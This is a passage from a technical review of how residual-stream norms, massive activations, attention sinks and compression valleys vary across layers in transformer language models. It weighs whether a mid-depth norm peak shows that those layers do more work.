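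Those researchers favor an explanation for why training produces ever larger updates that starts from the difficulty of erasing information in a pre-norm model. Suppose a layer needs to remove the first entry from two streams, (6, 8) and (12, 16). Both become (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length 1, so the layer must add the same update to each. The update (−6, 0) turns the first stream into (0, 8), but it turns the second into (6, 16), leaving half of the unwanted entry. The layer can delete the entry exactly only if the stream's length at that layer is predictable.

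Making old information small relative to the rest of the stream is easier than erasing it. If every layer writes a contribution a few per cent larger than the last, earlier contributions shrink as a share of the total. Because the stream is rescaled before each part of the model, those contributions also become smaller in the input that part receives. Franke and colleagues similarly argue that when the stream has a norm of √L, a later layer's update needs a norm of about √L to overwrite it.

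Researchers studying GPT-2 XL tested whether the larger updates come from the layers themselves or from something in the residual stream that survives rescaling. They fed the MLPs random vectors of a fixed size. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs still grew with depth at about the same rate as in normal use, so the growth is built into the trained layers, at least in that range. In the attention parts, the norms of the matrices that produce the output grew at about the same rate as the outputs. None of the MLP matrix norms grew at the expected rate, but the share of the MLP's intermediate entries that were active rose between about layers 5 and 20. The researchers said they did not fully understand the mechanism, and the idea that the growth serves to fade out old information remains a guess.

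Weight decay, which most developers use in training, also discourages large updates. It is a penalty that pulls a model's weights towards zero, and late layers would need large weights to make such updates. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that this leaves late layers with too little influence on a stream whose norm is already large. The learned constants in the normalisation steps can still make outputs large, because developers often exempt them from weight decay. Franke and colleagues think the large outputs in their own standard model probably come from these constants.

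These explanations predict growth because each layer adds to the output of the layers before it. The mechanisms they describe would work much the same way at layer 10 as at layer 25, so none of them gives the middle layers a special role.

### How the placement of normalisation changes the profile

The argument so far assumes that the model does not rescale the stream. In a post-norm model, layer normalisation rescales the stream after each addition to a length of exactly √d, where d is the model's width, and then applies its learned constants. For DistilBERT, which has a width of 768, the length before those constants apply is 27.7 at every layer. If Song and colleagues measured the stream after layer normalisation, the steady rise they found for DistilBERT mainly reflects the learned constants and cannot support their suggestion that information accumulates in the stream.

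Gemma 2 is a peri-norm model, so it rescales each part's output. This could explain why the norm in Gemma-2-2B grows by a factor of only 1.5 in Dhor and Chen's measurements, but a comparison of three models that differ in many ways can't settle whether it does. Rescaling doesn't guarantee small activations, because the learned constants applied afterward can make individual coordinates very large again. Chen and colleagues found a single value of about 158,000 in Gemma 2 27B.

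Franke and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation more directly. They trained three designs of about half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and tracked the norm of each layer's input. In the standard GPT design, this norm grows with depth. The second design, nGPT, rescales the stream to norm 1 after each update, which removes the growth. Such a model can't have an L2 peak, wherever its early and late processing meet. Their own design, anGPT, keeps the growth small with less computation than nGPT.

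Both of the alternative designs also replace addition with mixing. Instead of h + u, they compute h + α(u − h), where α is a learned number, so the model removes a fraction α of the old stream to make room for the same fraction of the new output. If h and u have length 1 and are perpendicular, the squared norm becomes

(1 − α)² + α² = 1 − 2α + 2α²

With α = 0.1, the squared norm is 0.82, so mixing in an unrelated output reduces the residual stream's norm to 0.91, whereas plain addition would have raised it to 1.41. nGPT then divides by the measured norm, while anGPT multiplies by a constant, about 1.10 in this example, to restore the expected norm. The shape of a norm profile depends on such design choices at least as much as on how a model divides its work among its layers.

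### How common a mid-depth peak is

The L2 norm of the residual stream at ordinary tokens appears to peak in the middle layers only rarely. It mostly rises with depth in GPT-2, OPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and where it falls in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, it does so near the end. For Gemma 2 and Qwen3, Dhor and Chen's factors show that the norm grows overall, but not how it changes in between. The Llama results matter most because Song and colleagues' LLaMa-3B presumably shares that design. The norm grows in LLaMA-7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, so an L2 peak in the middle of a 3B model would be an exception among Llama models.

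Selection may affect the plots from Franke and colleagues, who propose a way to limit norm growth and so have a reason to publish evidence of it. Peng and colleagues wanted cheaper hardware and Shemiranifar wanted to find layers to skip, so either could have reported a peak just as easily.

For other quantities, the evidence is thinner or more mixed. The largest single activation peaks in the middle of some models and elsewhere in others. The norms of the updates have no general pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs keep growing with depth, while the attention outputs stop following that trend at around layer 30 of 48. In Llama 3.1 70B, the attention and MLP outputs both grow more slowly than the residual stream.

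None of these studies reports the L1 norm, the one quantity for which Song and colleagues describe a clear peak in the middle layers. A growing L2 norm does not rule out an L1 peak, but it makes one less likely. An L2 norm that grows 4.5 per cent per layer doubles in about 16 layers. For the L1 norm to stay level over those layers, the ratio of L1 to L2 would have to halve, so the stream's length would have to become concentrated in far fewer coordinates. An L1 peak at ordinary tokens would then show where the activations are spread most widely relative to their growth, rather than where they are largest.

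## Tokens with extreme activations and the mid-depth plateau

The first token of a text by itself can make an averaged norm curve peak in the middle. In many models, its norm rises sharply within a layer or two, stays almost level through the middle of the network, and falls near the end. The researchers studying GPT-2 XL left this token out of their averages.

### How a massive activation forms and fades

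*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry of the residual stream whose absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a middle layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest value the paper lists for this model is 2,622, and the median is 0.2.

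Massive activations occur in the same few coordinates whatever the text, which are 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, but the tokens that have them vary between models. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B have them only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and LLaMA2-70B has them at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of" as well. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has them at the first full stop instead of the first token, unless the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a marker that many models place before every text. In that case, they appear at the BOS token instead of the full stop.

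Massive activations do not build up gradually. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in the output of layer 2, and in LLaMA2-13B in that of layer 4. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the process inside one such layer, layer 7 of Qwen3-4B:

1. Before layer 7, the first token's activations are about as large as those of other tokens.
2. At layer 7, the normalisation step in front of the MLP gives the first token a much longer vector than the others.
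3. The MLP amplifies that vector further, and its output is hundreds of times larger than anything in the stream before.
4. The layer adds this output to the stream, where it stays.

The second step is possible because RMSNorm's learned constants enlarge some coordinates more than others. With constants of 5 and 1, for example, the vectors (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.4) become (7, 0.2) and (1, 1.4). Both vectors start with a root mean square of 1, but they end with lengths of about 7.0 and 1.7. At layer 7, an unusually large share of the first token's length is in coordinates with large constants. Shi and colleagues conclude that the MLP is the main source of the massive activation, while the normalisation step regulates its scale.

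After that, the first token's norm and direction hardly change through the middle layers, because ordinary updates are too small to alter a massive activation much. In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme values stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32 and then shrink.

Reducing a token's norm from 1,000 to 100, for example, takes a total update of length at least 900. The updates to such a token must therefore be very large where the massive activation appears and where it disappears, but they can be small in between. A plot of the token's update norms would peak near both ends of the network, even though its residual stream norm plateaus in the middle.

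Sun and colleagues tested whether a model depends on these values by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity overflowed to infinity and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts was also harmless, leaving accuracy within 0.01 percentage points of the original. The model therefore depends on the large values, but they don't have to carry information about the particular text. Sun and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

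### Attention sinks

These constants affect attention. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the current and earlier tokens. A head's weights must sum to one, so it can't give every token a weight of zero. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, explain that when no token is relevant, the weight collects on a token with little content. This is usually the first token, since it is the only one that every token can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

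A sink lets a head output almost nothing, because the vector the head copies from the sink is close to zero. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose vector is zero and 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 10. The head's weighted sum has length 1, whereas it would have length 10 if the head gave all its weight to the second token.

A massive activation makes the sink token easy for attention heads to identify. After normalisation, the token's vector consists almost entirely of the same few coordinates in every text, so heads can learn to score that pattern highly. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, just after they appear. Shi and colleagues also find that sinks start in the layer after the one that creates the massive activation. When Sun and colleagues trained models with extra learned vectors that attention could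 use as constants, the models did not develop massive activations.

### How one token can create a peak

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. At some middle layer, 99 of them have a norm of 20 and the first has a norm of 1,000. The mean norm is

(99 × 20 + 1,000) / 100 = 29.8

so one token has raised the average by about half. The root mean square, which squares the norms before averaging them and then takes the square root, is about 102, although 99 of the 100 tokens have a norm of only 20. The squared norms add up to 1,039,600, and the first token accounts for 1,000,000 of that, or 96 per cent.

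To turn this into a norm profile, suppose every token starts with a norm of 10. By the late layers, the norms of ordinary tokens have grown to 25, while the first token's norm has fallen to 100 from a higher value in earlier layers.

| Depth | Ordinary tokens | First token | Mean | Root mean square | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 1,000 | 29.8 | 102 | 20 |
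| Late | 25 | 100 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 25 |

The mean norm peaks in the middle layers, and the root mean square peaks sharply there, but the norms of 99 of the 100 tokens grow from the first layer to the last, so the median has no peak.

The result also depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the mean would be about 21 in the middle layers and 25 in the late layers, so it would no longer peak in the middle. The root mean square still would, at about 37 compared with 25 in the late layers. Two researchers who average the same norms in the same model could therefore get differently shaped curves if one used shorter texts.

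### Why the whole representation looks compressed

One token with a large norm can also distort measures of how varied a layer's activations are. If each token's vector is a row of a matrix, the matrix's squared singular values divide the vectors' total squared length into shares, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy of these shares is high when they are about equal and close to zero when one direction has nearly everything. In many language models, this entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, a pattern researchers call a compression valley.

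Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single massive token is enough to cause this. Let M be the first token's squared norm and R the sum of the other tokens' squared norms. The largest singular value, σ₁, then satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α runs from 0, if all the other tokens are perpendicular to the first, to 1, if they all lie along the same line as it. The proof is short. σ₁² is the largest total squared length that any single direction can capture, and the first token's own direction already captures all of M, plus whatever part of the others lies along it.

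In the example, M is 1,000,000 and R is 39,600, so one direction has at least 96 per cent of the total even if α is zero. If the 99 ordinary tokens are perpendicular to one another, their entropy is at its maximum. Adding the first token cuts the entropy to at most about 7 per cent of the maximum for 100 tokens. The measure then indicates severe compression, although 99 of the 100 vectors are unchanged.

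Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters. They used 7,500 school mathematics problems for six models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but a single prompt for the models of 70 to 120 billion. In the six smaller models, the layer-to-layer changes in the BOS token's norm and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. This correlation is strong but not very surprising, because a dominant token forces the entropy down. Changes in the norm correlated less strongly, at 0.58, with changes in the share of heads with a sink at the BOS token.

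Their ablations, which remove one component of a model to measure what changes, are more informative. They removed what the MLP adds to the BOS token at the layers where massive activations appear, and left the rest of each layer unchanged.

| Model | MLP contributions removed | Compression | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | First layer | Gone | Gone |
| Qwen2 7B | Layers 3 and 4 | Gone | Gone |
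| Pythia 410M | Layers 5 to 7 | Gone | Still present |

In LLaMA3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink at the BOS token fell from 85–100 per cent to zero. So massive activations cause the measured compression in all three models. They also cause the sinks in two of them, but the sinks in Pythia 410M must have another cause.

The ablations don't show whether ordinary tokens become compressed too. Delisle and Tan (2026) provide figures that help answer this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured how much of the variance in a layer's activations, across tokens and texts, lies along the single direction in which the activations vary most. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, this share changes as follows.

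| Point in the network | Share of variance on one direction |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% |

In untrained copies of the model, the share stays between about 4 and 5 per cent at every layer, so training produces the plateau. The share drops from 64 to 6 per cent at the end because the final normalisation brings all the tokens to a similar size.

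Delisle and Tan then repeated the measurement at the middle layer of several models without the first token of each text. The share fell from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 97 to 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the ordinary tokens in those two models are not concentrated along one direction. In Pythia-160M, however, the share fell only from 92 to 88 per cent, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it hardly moved from 99.9. Other tokens in these models must therefore vary along that direction too, though there may be very few of them. In Qwen3-8B-Base, leaving out the tokens with a norm more than five times the median cut the share at layer 18 from 99 to 2.5 per cent. These made up 0.8 per cent of all tokens, or about one per text, since the texts were up to 128 tokens long.

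The dominant direction is important to the model but contains little information about the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's component along it with the average over all tokens, which raised perplexity from about 13 to about 100. Replacing it with the average for the token's position in the text did no measurable damage. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the massive values can be the same for every text.

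### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to divide a model's depth into three phases.

| Phase | Depth | Norms | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | No token dominates | Spread over many tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | The BOS token dominates | Mostly on sinks |
| Refine | 85–100% | Norms become more similar | Sharp patterns, such as attending to the previous token |

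They measure mixing by how evenly each token's attention is spread over the tokens it can attend to. This score is above 0.7 in the first few layers and drops abruptly to between 0.3 and 0.4 when massive activations appear. In the last phase, the BOS token's norm levels off or falls while the other tokens' norms rise steeply, and the ratio of the BOS norm to the others drops from over 1,000 to under 10. Most of this drop comes from the growth of ordinary tokens' norms, which starts at around 40 to 60 per cent of depth.

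Of the accounts related to the balancing claim, this one is the best developed. It ties norms to phases of processing, covers many models and includes interventions. But the norms that mark the phases belong to a few tokens, usually just the BOS token, rather than to the layers as a whole. The middle phase also reduces the exchange of information between tokens. This is a kind of control over information flow across positions in the text, but it doesn't require the middle layers to relate the early layers' output to the input required by late layers.

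The norm also stays large across too much of the network to single out the middle. The compression phase takes up 65 per cent of the depth on average. In LLaMA3 8B, the massive activation appears in the first layer, so the model has almost no mixing phase, whereas in Pythia 410M it appears at layer 5 of 24. Within a given model, it appears at the same layer for every text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hypothesize that the plateau lies in the middle because early layers build up context and late layers work on predicting the next token, which leaves the middle layers free to develop extreme values. If they are right, the middle layers face the fewest competing demands, which is nearly the opposite of having to balance early and late processing.

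Gemma 7B doesn't follow the usual pattern of norm changes. All its tokens start with high norms, then the norms of ordinary tokens shrink while the BOS token's norm stays high. The BOS token comes to dominate without any jump in its own norm, so a plot of norms averaged over tokens could dip in the middle instead of peaking. The phases in this model depend on the ratio of the BOS token's norm to the other tokens' norms, which a single averaged curve can't show.

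A transformer can avoid a compression valley in its middle layers. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares a standard model with one whose middle layers are narrower. The standard model's entropy drops almost to zero in the middle layers. The narrower design avoids this drop and also assigns a higher probability to the correct next token through much of its depth.

### How massive activations grow during training

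McClendon and colleagues trained a small 51-million-parameter model and analyzed checkpoints of the Pythia models. They found that the height of the plateau depends strongly on a training setting that has no special connection to the middle layers. Such a setting should have little influence if the height reflected how much work those layers do.

Massive activations appear early in training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them in Pythia 410M around step 1,000 of 143,000. They then grow to a peak and may decline. McClendon and colleagues attribute the peak to the training signal enlarging the values while weight decay shrinks them. In their runs, the peak height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the weight decay strength, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak. Without weight decay, they saw no peak within the period they observed.

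They also continued training from a point near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median size of activations kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent under the usual declining schedule. The comparison is less clear for the massive activation itself, which was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate.

Where the plateau begins depends partly on the random seed used in training. Across the runs compared, the layer in which the massive activation first appears changes with the seed, as does the token that carries it. Three versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in their seed also have none of their three largest coordinates in common.

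Large values may be more useful for training than for processing text. Because pre-norm models rescale each token before the next layer uses it, increasing the norm of an already dominant token changes little in what that layer computes. During training, the network passes corrections, called gradients, backwards through its layers, and a token that many others attend to receives gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides these gradients by the token's size, so a large norm keeps them small. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient's size multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95, as this explanation predicts. The test measures the effect of a large norm on gradients but does not establish that models develop massive activations for that reason.

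### Whether one token explains the reported peak

Massive activations are an obvious possible explanation for the curves that Song and colleagues report for LLaMa-3B, because Llama models have them and the averages may include the first token. They could easily produce high L2 norms through the middle layers, but they are a much less convincing cause of the L1 peak.

A few extreme coordinates can raise a token's L2 norm much more than its L1 norm, and the same is true of the averages across tokens. In a model of width 4,096, an ordinary token with an L2 norm of 20 spread evenly over its entries has an L1 norm of 20 × √4,096 = 1,280. If the first token is the same except for two extra values of 800 and 600, its L2 norm is about 1,000 but its L1 norm is only about 2,680. In a text of 100 tokens, this one token raises the mean L2 norm by 49 per cent and the mean L1 norm by 1 per cent. The L1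 effect is larger if the token's other entries also grow, as they can in Qwen2.5-7B, but it is still smaller than the L2 effect as long as the token's norm is concentrated in fewer coordinates than that of ordinary tokens.

The shape is also a problem, because massive activations typically produce an early jump and a long plateau, which could only loosely be called a peak around the middle layers. If Song and colleagues recorded updates instead of the residual stream, a massive token would produce spikes near the two ends of the network. A difference in text length could still explain why their HackerNews curve is flatter than their curve for The Pile, since a single token has less influence on the average of a longer text.

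Song and colleagues' variance curve does not settle whether massive activations explain the mid-depth plateau. These activations vary little relative to their size, but the absolute variation can still be large. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found a standard deviation of 141 across texts for the largest activation, compared with about 0.5 for typical ones. Massive activations could therefore produce a plateau in the variance curve or barely affect it, depending on how Song and colleagues reduced thousands of activations to one number.

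Nobody appears to have tested the one-token explanation on LLaMa-3B. The test would only require plotting the L1 and L2 norms of the residual stream with and without the extreme tokens. Leaving out the first position might not be enough. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, 91 per cent of the variance still lay on one direction after they dropped the first position, compared with 3 per cent when the BOS token was present. Excluding tokens with a norm-based cutoff, as they did for Qwen3-8B-Base, would be safer.

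## Whether a large norm means that a layer does more

Even if that test found a mid-depth norm peak at ordinary tokens in LLaMa-3B, the peak would support the balancing claim only if a larger norm meant that the layer did more.

### What normalisation removes

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, rms(h). If the vector doubles, so does the divisor, and the two changes cancel:

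RMSNorm(2h) = 2h / (2 × rms(h)) = RMSNorm(h)

Layer normalisation removes scale in the same way, since doubling a vector doubles both its mean and its standard deviation. Doubling the stream's length from 50 to 100 therefore doesn't change the update that the next part of the network computes. The divisor also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, but this matters only for very small vectors.

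We can therefore add a mid-depth peak to any pre-norm model without changing its predictions. Suppose we triple the stream after layer 10, triple every update from layer 11 to layer 20, and then divide the stream by three. Each part of the network still gets the same input after normalization, but the norm is three times as large in the middle layers. Standard models don't rescale the stream this way, but the example shows that a peak need not reflect any difference in what the network computes.

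Song and colleagues proposed a score that divides variance by the share of activations near zero. This score depends on the scale of the activations, which normalisation removes. Suppose they computed it on the residual stream, six inputs give one coordinate the values below, and anything under 3 in absolute value counts as near zero.

| | Original stream | Doubled stream |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4 | 8, 4, 2, −2, −4, −8 |
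| Variance | 7 | 28 |
| Share near zero | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Score | 10.5 | 84 |

Doubling the values in the residual stream quadruples their variance, halves the share near zero and makes the score eight times as large, but the next part of the model still receives the same input. The stream grows with depth in most models, so such a score would tend to favour late layers for that reason alone.

### How the norm weighs early content against late

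The stream's norm does matter when the model adds an update to it, because the model normalizes the copy of the stream that each component reads but adds the component's output to the unnormalized stream. On the most charitable reading of the balancing claim, the stream's norm in the middle of the network sets how much the earlier updates weigh against the later ones.

A larger norm in the middle layers gives the early layers a larger share of the final state if the later updates stay the same. Suppose the residual stream has norm 100 halfway through, and the later updates add up to a perpendicular vector of length 75. The final squared norm is 100² + 75² = 15,625, and the early layers contribute 10,000 of it, or 64 per cent. If the early state is twice as large and the later updates are unchanged, the final squared norm is 200² + 75² = 45,625, and the early layers contribute 40,000 of it,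 or about 88 per cent.

No particular balance requires a peak, though. Suppose the later layers instead erase 40 of the 100 and add a perpendicular 45. The final norm is √(60² + 45²) = 75, so the profile now peaks in the middle. The early content again holds 3,600 of 5,625, or 64 per cent, the same share as when the stream ended at 125. It is also hard to credit the middle layers with setting this balance, because the norm at layer 16 results from everything before it, and the weight of later content depends on the layers after it.

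The calculation treats updates as perpendicular to the stream, but real updates often are not, as the measurements in Llama 3.1 70B showed. It also holds the later updates fixed, although they would change. Doubling the stream does not change the next part's input, but that part's update then turns the stream less, so every part after it receives a slightly different input. Finally, a share of squared length does not measure influence, because two massive coordinates can account for nearly all of a token vector's length without carrying any information about the text.

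A researcher tested how far back the layers of GPT-2 XL reach by letting each part read the outputs of only a limited number of preceding layers. With the shortest reach, the model's loss (its average penalty for giving low probability to the correct next token) was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell most steeply as the reach grew from 10 to 25 layers. In a stream that grows 4.5 per cent per layer, a contribution that nothing erases shrinks relative to the stream by about a third over 10 layers and two thirds over 25, so the model evidently still uses content that norm growth has diluted substantially. The experiment can't give a precise rate of fading, because the limit stops affecting layers near the bottom once the reach covers all their predecessors.

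### Measuring the change instead of the length

If a layer's work is the change it makes to the residual stream, we should compare the size of its update, u, with the size of the stream it adds to, h. The relative update size is r = ‖u‖/‖h‖.

The angle of turn, θ, is the angle between the stream before the layer and the stream after it. With c for the cosine between update and stream, as before,

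cos θ = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

The two measures differ when an update lengthens or shortens the stream without turning it. Here are four updates to a stream of length 10:

| Update | Relative update size | Angle of turn | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 3, along the stream | 0.3 | 0° | 13 |
| Length 3, perpendicular | 0.3 | 16.7° | 10.4 |
| Length 3, against the stream | 0.3 | 0° | 7 |
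| Replaces the stream with a perpendicular vector of length 10 | 1.41 | 90° | 10 |

The new length is a poor guide to either measure. It is greatest after an update that leaves the next part's input unchanged, and the update that replaces everything doesn't change the length at all. A given update also turns a longer stream less. If the stream had length 20 instead of 10, the perpendicular update of length 3 would turn it by only 8.5 degrees.

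Because of normalisation, the angle is the more relevant measure of how an update changes the next component's input. The relative size also reflects changes in how easily later updates can turn the stream. Neither measures how useful the update is. Suppose the final output depends only on the second entry of the stream (10, 0.1). An update of (0, 0.2) triples that entry but turns the stream by just over one degree.

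### Where the changes are large

Csordás and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each layer's update by the L2 norm of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network, then drops sharply around the middle, most of all for attention. It stays low until the last few layers, where it seems to rise again. The drop comes at the depth where the updates switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it.

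In this model, the relative change per layer falls as the stream's norm rises, because the updates grow more slowly than the stream.

A layer can matter even if its relative update is small. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers, skipping a late layer had little effect on the outputs of subsequent layers but affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly adjusts next-token probabilities in small, largely independent steps. Both the norm and the relative update size are poor measures of this contribution.

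They also trained linear maps, which predict one set of numbers as weighted sums of another, from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model appears to spread similar processing over more layers, so each layer does less. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, a follow-up by Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), found that the share of its depth that a model uses effectively is roughly constant across model sizes and task difficulty, and is no higher in models trained for long reasoning.

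Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found a similar result in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, by measuring the angle between successive states of the residual stream. The first and last layers turn the stream by nearly 90 degrees. The layers in between turn it by much smaller, similar angles and don't change its norm much. About 99.6 per cent of tokens follow this pattern. The other 0.4 per cent hardly turn in the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of their documents, as one would expect if a massive activation keeps the stream's direction nearly fixed.

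In the Pythia family, the average turn per middle layer is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so a model with twice the depth makes turns about half as large. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues think that the middle layers work like an ensemble, a group of similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size e/ℓ, the errors combine to

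√ℓ × e/ℓ = e/√ℓ

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so this part of the loss should be proportional to 1/ℓ. Going from 12 to 48 layers would halve the error and quarter this part of the loss.

To check the prediction, they fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. The depth term falls as 1/ℓ^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with 1. They also trained small networks to imitate deeper ones. The exponent stayed close to 1 when the deeper network's layers had unrelated weights, but rose towards 3 with enough training when the layers shared weights, which made the stream follow a smooth path. In the language models, successive updates are nearly unrelated in direction, which again fits averaging better than a smooth path.

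The match in exponents is suggestive, but the researchers accept that other mechanisms could produce the same match. They also allow that groups of layers may specialize. They traced how Pythia-12B completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, and found that an earlier group of layers retrieves facts about the landmark and a later group extracts the name of the city. Such a division could involve an exchange between early and late processing somewhere in the middle. But the norms and angles show no sign of this division, and the researchers had to corrupt the input and restore individual states to find it.

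### The argument that a large norm means less work

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that later layers contribute less because the stream they add to has grown too large. This is nearly the opposite of the premise that a large norm means a layer does more, though they measure size by the variance of each layer's output rather than by a norm.

Their derivation starts with how a small change in the stream alters what comes out of an attention or MLP part. For a pre-norm model, this derivative is

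I + f′ × N′

The identity matrix I represents the stream, which carries the change unaltered. N′ describes how the normalisation step responds to the stream, and f′ describes how the attention or MLP part responds to its normalised input. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation σ, so N′ is proportional to 1/σ. If σ becomes ten times as large and f′ stays the same, the second term, f′N′, shrinks to a tenth. If σ grows enough, the derivative approaches I, and the layer passes on its input nearly unchanged.

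They then multiply these derivatives through the network and get an upper limit of the form

(1 + A/σ₁ + B/σ₁²) × (1 + A/σ₂ + B/σ₂²) × …

where A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially with depth, the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the model has. They take this to mean that very deep layers add almost nothing.

However, exponential growth is only the upper bound in their analysis, and the lower bound is linear. Their rule for a single layer multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, up to a constant. Each layer therefore raises σ by a roughly fixed amount, so the variance grows with the square of the depth, and the product then has no fixed limit.

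A bigger problem is that the derivation treats the weights of all layers as random numbers with the same spread, but exponential growth like that of GPT-2 XL requires updates that grow in proportion to the stream. Such growth is a sign that updates have not become small relative to the stream, though they may lengthen it more than they change its direction. The argument still supports the narrower claim that, for given weights, a larger stream makes a layer's contribution count for less.

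Measurements support the claim that late layers often change the stream's direction only slightly. Sun, Song and colleagues express the angle between states as a fraction of 180 degrees and average it over 256,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-7B the average falls below 0.2, or 36 degrees, after layer 18, and in LLaMA2-13B it approaches zero over the last third of the network. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalize. The late layers resemble one another in the pre-norm model, while the early layers do in the post-norm model. This is good evidence that where a model normalizes helps determine where it makes its large changes.

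### Shrinking the variance

The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ:

input to layer ℓ = Norm(h) × 1/√ℓ

At layer 16, the factor is 1/4, which reduces the variance of the input to a sixteenth. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the final layer reached about 175 by the end of training without the factor and about 25 with it. The factor lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with one billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered training loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

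Why the factor helps is less clear. If the weights stayed the same, a smaller input would generally make a late layer's update smaller, so the benefit has to come from what the layers learn. The theory doesn't explain the benefit either. In the modified bound, the main term for each layer is A/(ℓσ), which shrinks at least as fast as 1/ℓ^1.5 if σ² grows linearly or faster. With A and B fixed, the product therefore stays below a constant, and Sun, Song and colleagues blame this same behaviour for the weakness of standard pre-norm models.

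Other groups have had mixed results. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compared models using three measures of how much they rely on their later layers. It found no discernible benefit from LayerNorm Scaling, which instead seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a rival design, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256, even though the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* does link greater depth to higher variance in the last layer and poorer use of layers, but its deeper models also had more parameters, since only width was held constant.

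Reducing the stream's variance may improve a model's predictions without making its late layers do more. This suggests that variance alone doesn't determine how much those layers do, and that neither a large nor a small stream reliably indicates how useful its layers are.

### Evidence that the norm tracks reasoning

The best argument that the norm indicates how much a layer does comes from Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*. They measure the L2 norm of the residual stream at each token and layer as models, mainly Qwen3, write their answers. They compare it with the activity of "reasoning features", which they find using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to express a layer's state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature counts as a reasoning feature if it is much more active when the model works through a question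 step by step than when it answers directly.

Both the norm and the five strongest reasoning features stay fairly low through the early and middle layers, then rise sharply in the last quarter. Their rank correlation across layers is 0.84 to 0.88 in the four models reported, including Llama 3 8B. The norm also correlates with the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, at 0.52 to 0.67 over the last quarter of the layers.

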